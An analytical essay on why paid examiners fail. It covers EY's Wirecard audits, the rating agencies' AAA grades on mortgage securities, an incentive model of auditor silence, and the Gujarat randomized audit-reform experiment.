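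EY had been less sceptical that spring. While KPMG was drafting its report, EY wrote to Wirecard's management and the chairman of its supervisory board that publishing KPMG's findings alone risked "misinterpretation", according to City AM's *EY told Wirecard that KPMG audit ‘risked misinterpretation’*. This could be read as siding with the client, though EY also had a professional argument, since KPMG was applying a stricter standard of evidence than an ordinary audit requires. But even an ordinary audit needs better evidence of €1 billion in cash than a trustee's letter.

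### The findings against EY and the trial of Markus Braun

The parliamentary inquiry's final report, published in June 2021, heavily criticised EY for repeatedly approving the accounts. In April 2023 APAS ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking new audit clients "of public interest", which include listed companies. The Independent's *EY fined over audits of failed German payments firm Wirecard* (2023) reported that EY could keep its existing clients.

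APAS also fined five current and former EY auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It closed the cases of seven others because they had given up their licences, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*.

APAS did not formally decide in 2023 whether EY had acted negligently or intentionally. The Irish Times reported a year later, citing people with direct knowledge of the investigation, that APAS considered the audits "at the very least" negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. EY dropped its appeal in March 2024 but still disputed some of the findings. Whether EY acted intentionally matters for the investors' lawsuits against it, because German law caps damages for negligent audits.

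The finding does not show whether any individual auditor knew about the fraud. In late 2020, APAS told prosecutors in Munich that it saw signs of potentially criminal conduct at EY, and they opened investigations into current and former partners. Those investigations were still open in April 2024. German law sets a very high threshold for proving intent, so a failure to prove intent is weaker evidence of innocence than an acquittal would be.

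Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with two other former managers. He denies the charges and says that the Asian business was real and that others, led by the fugitive executive Jan Marsalek, diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the judges called this theory "speculation" and said they had seen no sign that the business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. The verdict will not decide whether EY's audits were adequate, and EY would have failed to notice that the cash was missing even if Braun's defence were true.

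### Deception, incompetence or capture?

EY describes Wirecard as a "collusive fraud", meaning that several people worked together to deceive its auditors. Collusion makes an audit much harder because an auditor usually checks a manager's claim against a document from somebody outside the company, and that check doesn't work if the outsider is helping the manager. The trustee's assurance in 2016 and the later fabricated bank documents fit EY's description.

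Wirecard's former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, has also admitted forging documents that reached KPMG and EY, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). He denies involvement in the wider fraud. He forged the documents in early 2020, after EY had approved the accounts for 2016 to 2018, so they cannot explain those approvals.

Deception also does not explain why EY went three years without contacting OCBC directly. If EY had done so, forgers might have faked a reply, as they later did with the Philippine banks, or somebody at a bank might have lied, but the deception would have had to get past a direct inquiry. Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in Braun's trial, said that if EY had acted differently, "the whole issue would have been uncovered more than a year earlier." The evidence best supports the explanation that the deception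 succeeded because EY's work was incompetent.

The evidence that Wirecard captured EY is weaker than the evidence of capture at Enron. EY stood to lose Wirecard's fees if it refused to approve the accounts. BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* reports that EY approved the 2016 accounts, perhaps to please the client, although its audit had raised some 20 issues, several of them substantial. At Enron, however, investigators found messages celebrating the fees and notes about removing a critic at the client's request. Press accounts of Wambach's and APAS's findings on Wirecard describe missing evidence and poor judgment, but do not link either to EY's fees.

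KPMG's investigation also shows that client payment does not always produce a favourable report, since Wirecard was KPMG's client too and KPMG still refused to confirm the revenue. But the supervisory board had hired KPMG to test the allegations, and KPMG had no earlier opinions on Wirecard to defend, whereas EY had several. If EY had decided in 2019 that the trustee's letters were not enough, it would have had to explain why it had accepted them before. The need to defend past opinions could bias an auditor even if the fee were trivial, and the pressure would grow each year the auditor approved the accounts.

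## Why did rating agencies give top grades to mortgage securities that failed?

A credit rating is a forecast, so nobody can verify it when it is issued, whereas EY could have verified Wirecard's cash. From 2004 to 2007 the two largest rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of securities backed by American home loans. Many of the loans were subprime, which means they went to borrowers with weak credit records. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that by 2010 the agencies had cut over 90% of the AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, the grades for risky debt. An honest forecaster can also be this wrong, so the downgrades alone do not show that the banks paying for the ratings had captured the agencies.

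### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages of equal size, each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, and a loan in default is worth nothing. (In practice the lender recovers something by selling the house.) The bank sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments, divided into slices called tranches. The junior tranches, worth 20% of the pool, absorb the first losses. The senior tranche, worth the other 80%, loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

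If borrowers default independently, because one loses a job and another falls ill, about ten will default, and the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 0.08%. The senior slice is then very safe, even though every loan in the pool is risky.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall across the country. Each borrower has a 37% chance of defaulting if prices fall and a 7% chance if they don't, so the overall chance of defaulting is still 10%. But if prices fall, about 37 borrowers default and the senior slice loses about a fifth of its value. The slice's chance of losing money has risen from one in 1,200 to one in ten.

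Whether the senior slice deserves an AAA rating therefore depends on correlation, the tendency of defaults to happen together. Correlation is hard to estimate because nationwide slumps are rare.

Banks then combined lower-rated slices from many mortgage pools into a new pool, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and sliced that too. This made correlation matter even more. In the example, a slump would wipe out a junior slice that covers losses between 10% and 20% of its pool, along with the same slice of every similar pool. A CDO made of such slices would then be worthless, including its AAA slice.

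S&P's CDO model ran 100,000 simulations, but they relied on assumed correlations. Richard Gugliada, who had led S&P's CDO group, told the Senate subcommittee that S&P set the correlation for mortgage securities at 40 out of 100, and that the crisis showed it should have been 80 or 90. The CDO models at both agencies also took the existing ratings of the mortgage slices as given, so any error in those ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

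### How rating a security differed from auditing a company

The bank arranging a deal sent the agency data on the loans and a plan for the slices. An analyst used a model to estimate how much of the pool had to absorb losses before the senior slice did. Analysts and bankers often negotiated over the details. A committee then voted on the rating, and the agency published it if the bank accepted it.

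In a summary of its staff's 2008 examination, the SEC (2009) told the Senate that the three large rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not verified the loan data. No rule required them to, whereas an auditor has to gather evidence for the client's figures.

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but mortgage securities gave them more power over the agencies. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion has to find a new auditor, whereas a bank that disliked an agency's rating could leave that agency off the deal. Agencies generally earned their full fee only if the bank used their rating. The same few investment banks also arranged deal after deal, so a strict rating on one security could cost an agency many later fees. S&P charged up to $750,000 to rate a CDO, and its revenue from rating mortgage securities and related CDOs rose from about $64 million in 2002 to $265 million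 in 2006.

Banks could therefore shop for ratings, which makes published ratings too generous even if every agency is honest. If three agencies estimate that a deal needs a cushion of 18%, 20% and 22%, the bank will choose the agency that said 18%. Agencies that notice they are losing business this way then have a reason to lower their estimates. In 2004 S&P lost a deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho after asking for at least 10% more protection than Moody's. An S&P employee wrote that the agency needed to address the difference before future deals.

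Investors had reasons to want lenient ratings as well as strict ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* explains that the capital a bank had to hold against its securities depended on their ratings, and that savings banks could not own bonds rated below investment grade. Insurers, pension funds and money market funds faced similar limits. A fund manager who wanted higher returns within these rules could benefit from a risky security rated AAA, even while doubting the rating.

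### The downgrades

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

House prices peaked in 2006, and by January 2007 nearly 10% of subprime loans were behind on payments, but the agencies kept issuing AAA ratings. In the first week of July 2007, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. On 10 July it put 612 subprime securities under review, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. Moody's downgraded several hundred in the same week. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 8,000 mortgage securities and CDOs, originally worth about $534 billion.

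The figures below show the share of AAA mortgage securities that had fallen to a junk rating by February 2010. The Senate subcommittee compiled them from BlackRock data. Prime loans went to borrowers with good credit, and Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income.

| Year issued | Prime, fixed rate | Alt-A, fixed rate | Subprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 53% |
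| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

A downgrade to junk means that the agency now expects a much higher risk of loss, not that a loss has occurred, and agencies that had just been badly wrong may have overcorrected. Still, an AAA rating is supposed to mean that such a downgrade is very unlikely, and here it happened to most of the securities issued in two consecutive years.

### Pressure inside the agencies

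Richard Michalek, a lawyer who analysed deals at Moody's, testified that several banks had asked for his removal because he examined their deals too closely. He named Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs. Goldman's representative had praised his thoroughness while asking for a different lawyer. Michalek's manager at the time corroborated his account. Yuri Yoshizawa, a senior Moody's manager, confirmed that she had taken analysts off banks' deals after complaints, but said she did so to protect them from abuse. She could not recall ever banning the abusive banker instead. Andersen had likewise moved Carl Bass, a strict reviewer, after a client complained about him.

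Commercial pressure also affected the models. In 2005 Frank Parisi, a research director at S&P, wrote that S&P could have released a better mortgage model months earlier if it had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that a stricter method would ruin the agency's mortgage business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch. S&P had a new CDO model nearly ready in the summer of 2005 but took more than a year longer to introduce it, partly because it could not decide what to do about the CDOs it had already rated.

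When S&P revised its subprime model in July 2006, it required 40% more protection for new securities but did not retest existing ones that held the same kinds of loans. Moody's made a similar choice. Both told the Senate subcommittee that borrowers' actual payments were better evidence than a model. That argument is reasonable for old loans, but many of these loans were less than a year old, and their interest rates had yet to rise. In an October 2005 email, an S&P manager gave other reasons for not retesting: a shortage of staff, a lack of suitable models, and concern about disrupting the market. Several S&P employees confirmed in interviews that these were the real reasons.

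Moody's was severely short of staff. One of its analysts recalled that seven lawyers in the CDO group handled 40 to 60 deals a year in 1999, while about 12 handled more than 600 in 2006. Moody's was highly profitable at the time, and its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said the market had grown faster than the company could hire.

A CDO called Vertical shows how bias can enter a rating without anyone deciding to cheat. In April 2007 S&P's analysts complained that a UBS banker would not give them the information they needed, and a senior director remarked that such deals were "likely not to perform". One slice narrowly failed S&P's test. The analysts kept looking, found an error in their own modelling that had made the result too harsh, and passed the slice. The correction may well have been right, but analysts who recheck a model only when the client dislikes the result will miss errors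 in the client's favour. S&P rated the top three slices AAA on 10 April, and by January 2010 all three were in default.

The emails show that banks pressured analysts and that analysts often gave in, but investigators selected these emails because they were damaging, so they can't be used to estimate how many ratings changed. Agencies sometimes resisted. In 2007, when Merrill Lynch agreed to a higher fee for a CDO on the understanding that Moody's would seek "some middle ground" on the ratings, Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of the fee.

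McDaniel denied that analysts faced pressure to inflate ratings, according to American Banker's *Moody's, S&P Execs Defend Their Precrisis Performance*. But he had described the incentive to inflate ratings in a March 2007 email quoted in Risk.net's *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*. He wrote that the market "penalizes quality" by giving business to whichever agency asks for the smallest cushion against losses.

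The SEC's examiners were more cautious, and their findings showed an opportunity for bias more than proof of it. They found that people with key roles in rating a deal could also take part in discussing its fee, and that analysts seemed aware of their firm's interest in winning the business. The agencies had not taken steps to keep such interests from influencing ratings. The examiners also found that analysts had departed from the models' results without recording why. Researchers could test whether those departures favoured the banks.

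### Which securities got the most generous ratings?

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the size of the AAA slices of 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 with the size that one leading agency's own model implied. In a working version of the paper, they reported that the actual slices were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

Griffin and Tang found that the likely good reasons for an agency to overrule its model, such as a skilled manager running the CDO, explained little of the difference. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The model's unadjusted results were more accurate than the adjusted ratings, which suggests that analysts were not adding useful information that the model lacked.

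Rating agencies also seem to have rated large clients' securities more generously. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) examines mortgage securities that private issuers sold between 2000 and 2006. Agencies rated a greater share of each deal AAA when the issuer was large, which left a smaller cushion against losses. When the market fell, large issuers' securities lost more value than small issuers' did, mainly among those issued from 2004 to 2006. The price falls could partly reflect investors' worries about the issuers themselves, some of which were in trouble by then.

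That objection doesn't apply to the initial yields investors demanded. A companion paper, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that during the boom large issuers had to pay higher yields than small issuers on similar securities with the same rating. Investors apparently suspected that large issuers' ratings were generous and wanted compensation, so they were not completely deceived, though some regulated investors also wanted higher yields within the AAA grade.

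Becker and Milbourn found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and got worse at predicting default. This fits the idea that agencies become more lenient when clients can go elsewhere. But the study covered ratings of corporate bonds and their issuers, not mortgage securities, and Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were rising for other reasons.

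Later evidence from government debt is mixed on whether competition raises ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller rival, did.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that in the CDO market, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If banks had only been shopping among honest agencies, the slices with one rating should have been riskier, since the other agency may have refused to rate them AAA. The agencies also adjusted their results upward when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. The paper calls this catering, meaning that an agency changes its own judgment to keep the client.

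### Could bad forecasts explain the failure?

The agencies' main defence was that they had misjudged the housing market, like almost everyone else. In *Testimony of Deven Sharma*, S&P's president said the firm had never expected such severe declines and would not have given many of the ratings if it had. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also thought a nationwide plunge in house prices was unlikely. The mistake was easier to make because subprime loans had little history, and most of it came from years when prices were rising. A former Moody's manager compared this to using a century of Antarctic weather to forecast the weather in Hawaii.

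The banks' losses support this defence. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the greatest CDO losses fell on large arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on insurers such as AIG. They had believed their own models and kept the slices that seemed safest. A bank that knew its AAA securities were bad would have had strong reason to sell them. The downgrades of prime securities also support the defence, since the agencies downgraded to junk 92% of the 2007 AAA securities backed by fixed-rate prime loans, about the same proportion as for subprime.

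But a shared mistake about house prices would have affected large and small issuers alike. It would not explain why the weakest CDOs received the largest adjustments, why an agency became more lenient when its rival was, or why banks could get strict analysts removed. It also would not explain why the agencies did not update old ratings after building models they considered better.

The agencies' data were poor partly by their own choice, too. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. S&P bought data on several million loans, but Frank Raiter, who led its mortgage group until 2005, said that management would not pay for the work needed to use it. He said S&P already rated around 92% of these deals, so a better model would bring in no extra revenue. S&P disputed this and said it had made a serious effort to analyse the data. If Raiter was right,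 commercial incentives explain some of what looks like incompetence.

Forecasting error and capture therefore both seem necessary to explain the failed ratings. Removing the adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured would have made the AAA slices smaller, but many of the remaining AAA securities would probably still have failed because the model assumed far too little correlation. Forecasting error best explains why the failure reached almost the whole market, including prime loans, while capture better explains why ratings were especially generous for weak deals and valuable clients. None of the studies shows how much of the total damage each caused.

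It is also unclear how many people at the agencies knew the ratings were too high. In December 2006 an S&P analyst wrote to colleagues that he hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Seven months later Ian Bell, who ran S&P's European structured finance ratings, wrote privately that if the firm ever suffered "an Arthur Andersen event", the cause would be arrogance. He said that he had never seen a more ethical organisation and that greed played little part in its decisions.

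## Which incentives explain the three failures?

Andersen, EY and the rating agencies all took their fees from the companies they judged. But so did thousands of other examiners whose judgments proved correct, so client payment alone can't explain the three failures. A better explanation must identify when a paid examiner gains by approving something false, and what might lead an examiner to do so without intending to gain.

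### When silence pays

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of an audit as the market's estimate of the chance that the auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounts and report it. An auditor can fail at either step. EY did not discover for years that Wirecard's cash was missing. Andersen discovered several problems at Enron but approved the accounts anyway.

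*On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's reasoning about why an auditor might keep quiet. The first audit costs more than later ones because a new auditor has to learn how the client's business works. Suppose the first costs $12 million and each later one $8 million. A firm that expects to keep the client for five years might bid $9 million a year to beat its rivals. It would lose $3 million in the first year and earn $1 million in each of the next four, breaking even in the fourth year. The later earnings are the future client profit, which the firm would lose if the client changed auditors, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

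An auditor that gives in to a client and approves false accounts also risks losing its other clients if the truth comes out, because an audit from a discredited firm no longer reassures investors. DeAngelo treated the profit from those other clients as a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught cheating. Large firms have more clients to lose, so on this view they should be more independent than small ones.

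The trade-off arises whenever an auditor earns more by keeping a client than by replacing it. Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and noted that nobody had shown auditing to have a significant learning curve, but the trade-off doesn't depend on one.

In simplified form, an auditor who has found a serious problem gains by staying silent if

p × V > d × L

Here p is the chance that an honest report loses the client, V is the future client profit, d is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

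Suppose V is $50 million, p is 0.5, d is 0.05 and L is $300 million. The auditor then expects to lose $25 million by being honest and $15 million by staying silent, so it is financially better off staying silent. Each change below alters one term of this case, with amounts in millions of dollars. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Expected cost of honesty (p × V) | Expected cost of silence (d × L) | What pays |
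|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 15 | Silence |
| Rotation cuts V to 10 | 5 | 15 | Honesty |
| An outside body appoints the auditor, so p is 0 | 0 | 15 | Honesty |
| Back-checks raise d to 0.2 | 25 | 60 | Honesty |
| A liability cap cuts L to 4 | 25 | 0.2 | Silence |

A rule that changes a term too little may have no effect. In this example, the auditor profits from staying silent unless V falls below $30 million, so a rotation rule that cut V to $35 million would not change the auditor's choice. Back-checks would change it only if they raised d above about 8%.

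Some of the values in the table are also extreme. For p to reach zero, the client must have no influence over the body that appoints the auditor. A liability cap limits damages but doesn't stop other clients from leaving, so L would fall to $4 million only if the auditor had nothing else to lose. Andersen lost its clients over the Enron scandal and the criminal case, and a cap on damages would not have kept them.

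The inequality applies to an auditor who already knows about the problem. Looking for a problem takes time and may annoy the client, so an auditor who would rather not report one has little reason to look. The law can make this worse if it caps damages for negligence but not for deliberate wrongdoing, because an auditor who never looks then risks less than one who finds a problem and hides it.

### The firm, the office and the partner

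An audit firm can have good reason to want an honest report that the partner in charge would rather avoid. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined 6,747 American companies that the largest accounting firms audited in 1996. By their measure, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the business that firm audited. But 499 local offices did the work, some with only one listed client, and the average client made up about 8% of its office's total. Losing a big client can force an office to cut staff, and partners' pay may fall too.

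If exposure would cost the firm $2 billion in lost business and the other terms stay the same, the firm's expected cost is $25 million for honesty and $100 million for silence, so honesty is better for the firm financially. But a partner who would lose $4 million in future pay if the client left, and $10 million if a false report were exposed, has an expected cost of $2 million for honesty and only $0.5 million for silence.

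The timing of these losses also matters. If the chance of exposure is 5% each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%, but by then the partner may have retired.

Andersen's staff may also have underestimated what the firm stood to lose. It had about 350 local offices in 84 countries. Employees shared a belief, according to *Inside Arthur Andersen* (2003), that the acts of one office or person did not reflect on the whole firm, but clients and prosecutors held the whole firm responsible.

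Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were stricter with the clients they depended on most, the opposite of what we would expect if fees were the main influence. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, those that were large relative to their audit office were more likely to receive a going-concern warning, which tells investors that the company may not survive the next year. In a broader sample, such clients also had smaller accruals, the parts of reported profit that don't correspond to cash received or paid. This suggests that auditors gave them less room to manipulate their earnings. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study that also found that auditors were stricter with clients that were large for their office.

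Reynolds and Francis attributed the result to the greater danger that a failed audit at a large company poses to the auditor. For example, a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have claimed more than the annual worldwide revenue of any big accounting firm. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC in 2000 to dispute one of the agency's reasons for proposing limits on consulting.

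The finding is evidence against the simple theory that clients buy their auditors' leniency, but it is less informative about a client like Enron. Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales, not from its fees. Logarithms shrink the difference between a giant company and an ordinary one, so the measure depends heavily on how many clients an office has. It would barely reflect a single client's dominance of a large office, and it leaves out consulting fees. Going-concern warnings are also about a company's prospects, and an auditor could be strict about those while tolerating dubious accounting.

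### The cost of admitting past mistakes

An auditor who approved last year's accounts has another reason to approve this year's, because objecting may mean explaining why they did not object before. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) suggests how this could lead to a cover-up. In the first year, the auditor lets the client use an accounting method that the rules barely allow. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor would have to explain the earlier approval in order to object. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, both are hiding what they have done. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about Andersen but do not trace the four steps in the Enron audits.

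The model can include this pressure as a term, R, for what the auditor loses by revealing that its earlier opinions were wrong. The auditor then does better by staying silent if p × V + R is greater than d × L. If R is $20 million, the auditor in the starting case stays silent even when p is zero, because R alone is greater than d × L, which is $15 million. Protecting an auditor from dismissal would therefore not be enough if it had to expose its own mistakes. EY was in this position by 2019, and S&P had a similar reason not to retest securities it had already rated.

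Many people would also rather risk a large loss than accept a smaller one for sure, as Moore and colleagues note. An honest report can bring an immediate loss of income and an argument with people the auditor works with every day, whereas the penalty for silence may never come. Andersen took this kind of risk by keeping Enron as a client. When its managers discussed that decision in February 2001, they described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling", according to an email reported by CNN Money (2002).

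### Bias without a calculation

In the explanations so far, the auditor knows the truth and weighs the consequences of telling it. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception. They argue that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, usually without noticing. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) add that self-interest influences people automatically, while professional duty requires deliberate thought.

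One of the three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* tested this on 139 auditors from a large accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that a potential investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 4% of the time.

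The auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Andersen and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The imagined employer still had an effect, even though they had no real fee at stake. But the experiment had no neutral group, so the investor's auditors may have been too strict rather than the company's too lenient. The auditors also gave their own valuations in each case, and the difference between the groups' valuations was not statistically significant.

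The other two experiments used members of the public. In one, 112 people negotiated the price of a fictional company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. The advisers then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

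Whether advisers received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business made no significant difference to the bias, although the experimenters had expected money to increase it. In the last experiment every adviser received a fixed fee, and a similar gap appeared even when advisers never met their clients.

If auditors behave the same way, simply working for the client may bias them, and a larger penalty would do little to stop it, because an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are correct doesn't expect anyone to expose them as false. But the experiments are weak evidence on how much money matters. The experiment on pay had only 56 advisers, split among three pay schemes, and the basic bonus for accuracy was $3. The advisers had also just helped one side in a negotiation, which an auditor is not supposed to do.

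Researchers have drawn opposite policy conclusions from the evidence on bias. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman and Loewenstein) told the SEC to "forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions" and eliminate the conflicts of interest instead. *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* (Nelson, 2006) replied that Moore and colleagues had given too little weight to how the reforms after Enron changed incentives for auditors and their clients, and called for more research. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) answered that doing nothing was the greater risk. The experiments can't settle the dispute, since none tested the threat of a lawsuit or the loss of a career.

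### Lenient rivals and expert clients

A client with several auditors to choose from may not need to pressure any of them. If one auditor in five is lenient, a client that approaches three has a 49% chance of finding at least one lenient auditor. Strict auditors may then lower their standards as they lose work. In the model, lenient rivals raise p because the client can switch to them.

The evidence for this is much better for ratings than for audits. Moore and colleagues suggest that an audit firm's low opening bid may signal to the client that the firm will be accommodating. They cite one study in which low bids made auditors more willing to give in to clients, but also research that suggests otherwise. They acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

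An auditor may also defer to a client who knows more about the subject. Emory Business' *Exploring the scholarly inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (2015) describes research in which a lack of scepticism kept auditors from spotting problems in complex estimates. Unconscious biases can also make auditors less likely to check a client's explanation against other evidence, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Biases jeopardize audit quality*. An auditor paid by the government could still defer in this way, because the client would still know more. Enron's partnerships and Wirecard's trustee arrangement both required a lot of explanation from managers.

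How much deference matters is uncertain. In the experiment with former Andersen staff, some auditors had to work out the correct accounting before judging the company's version, while others saw the company's version first. The experimenters suspected that people would accept somebody else's figures more readily, but the order made no significant difference.

### How the three cases compare

At Enron, the decisive term was probably V, the value that Duncan and the Houston office placed on keeping the client. Andersen had audited Enron since its creation in 1985, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, and hoped for much higher fees. Consulting made such clients more valuable. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999, non-audit services brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Studies disagree on whether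 those fees biased audits.

Andersen also had a late chance to act. On 20 August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, called an Andersen employee with her concerns, and the employee passed them to senior managers on the account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Exec Warned Auditors on Practices*. Enron did not announce its restatement until November.

None of the model's four original terms clearly explains EY's failure at Wirecard. Writing to the bank would have cost EY almost nothing, and there is no good evidence that EY avoided this for fear of the answer. The consequences of admitting past mistakes may help explain why EY approved the 2018 accounts, but they can't explain why EY first accepted such poor evidence.

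For the mortgage ratings, p mattered most, because a bank could quickly replace a strict agency with a more lenient one. The chance of exposure was also low in the short run. But the model explains only why agencies favoured some deals, not the forecasting errors that affected the whole market.

These are judgments made after the event, and nobody recorded how likely the auditors thought they were to be exposed. It is easy to choose values of d and L that make any failure look rational. The three cases also leave out the many audits in which similar incentives did no visible harm, so we can't conclude from Enron's long relationship with its auditor, for example, that long relationships cause failures.

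| | Enron | Wirecard | Mortgage ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause of failure | Andersen gave way on problems it had seen, and Enron hid others | Poor checks allowed a deception to succeed | Bad forecasts, plus leniency towards weak deals and valuable clients |
| Size of the client | About $52 million in fees in 2000, roughly 0.5% of Andersen's revenue | Company worth up to €24 billion; importance of its fees to EY unclear | A few banks with many deals, at up to $750,000 per CDO |
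| Tenure | 1985 to January 2002 | About a decade | A new job for each deal, often from the same bank |
| Other services sold | About $27 million in 2000; Andersen also advised on deals it audited | No clear link to the failure | Analysts negotiated deal structures with banks as part of the rating |
| Who or what exposed the problem | Watkins raised it internally; Enron's restatement made it public | The Financial Times, short-sellers and KPMG | Borrowers' defaults |
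| Decisive term | V, for the partner and the office | None clearly; R may have contributed | p |
| Evidence of capture | Fairly strong, though weak for deliberate fraud by Andersen | Weak | Strong for some deals, weak as an explanation of the market-wide failure |

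## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the auditor?

If auditors go easy on clients for fear of losing them, taking the choice of auditor away from the client should make auditors more honest. The best test of this idea comes from factories in India, where researchers could check the auditors' reports by having the pollution measured again.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each plant in the scheme hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

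The scheme had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), much less than it usually cost to take the samples and analyse them in a laboratory.

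Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

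- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own. These were the back-checks.
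- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. For airborne particles, the old system's auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit. The back-checks found 59% of them above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, as the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit shows:

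| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks found more very clean plants, and more dirty ones, than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only hiding pollution would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse. Many auditors were probably inventing a safe number because that was cheaper than taking a sample.

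Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they were stricter with the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

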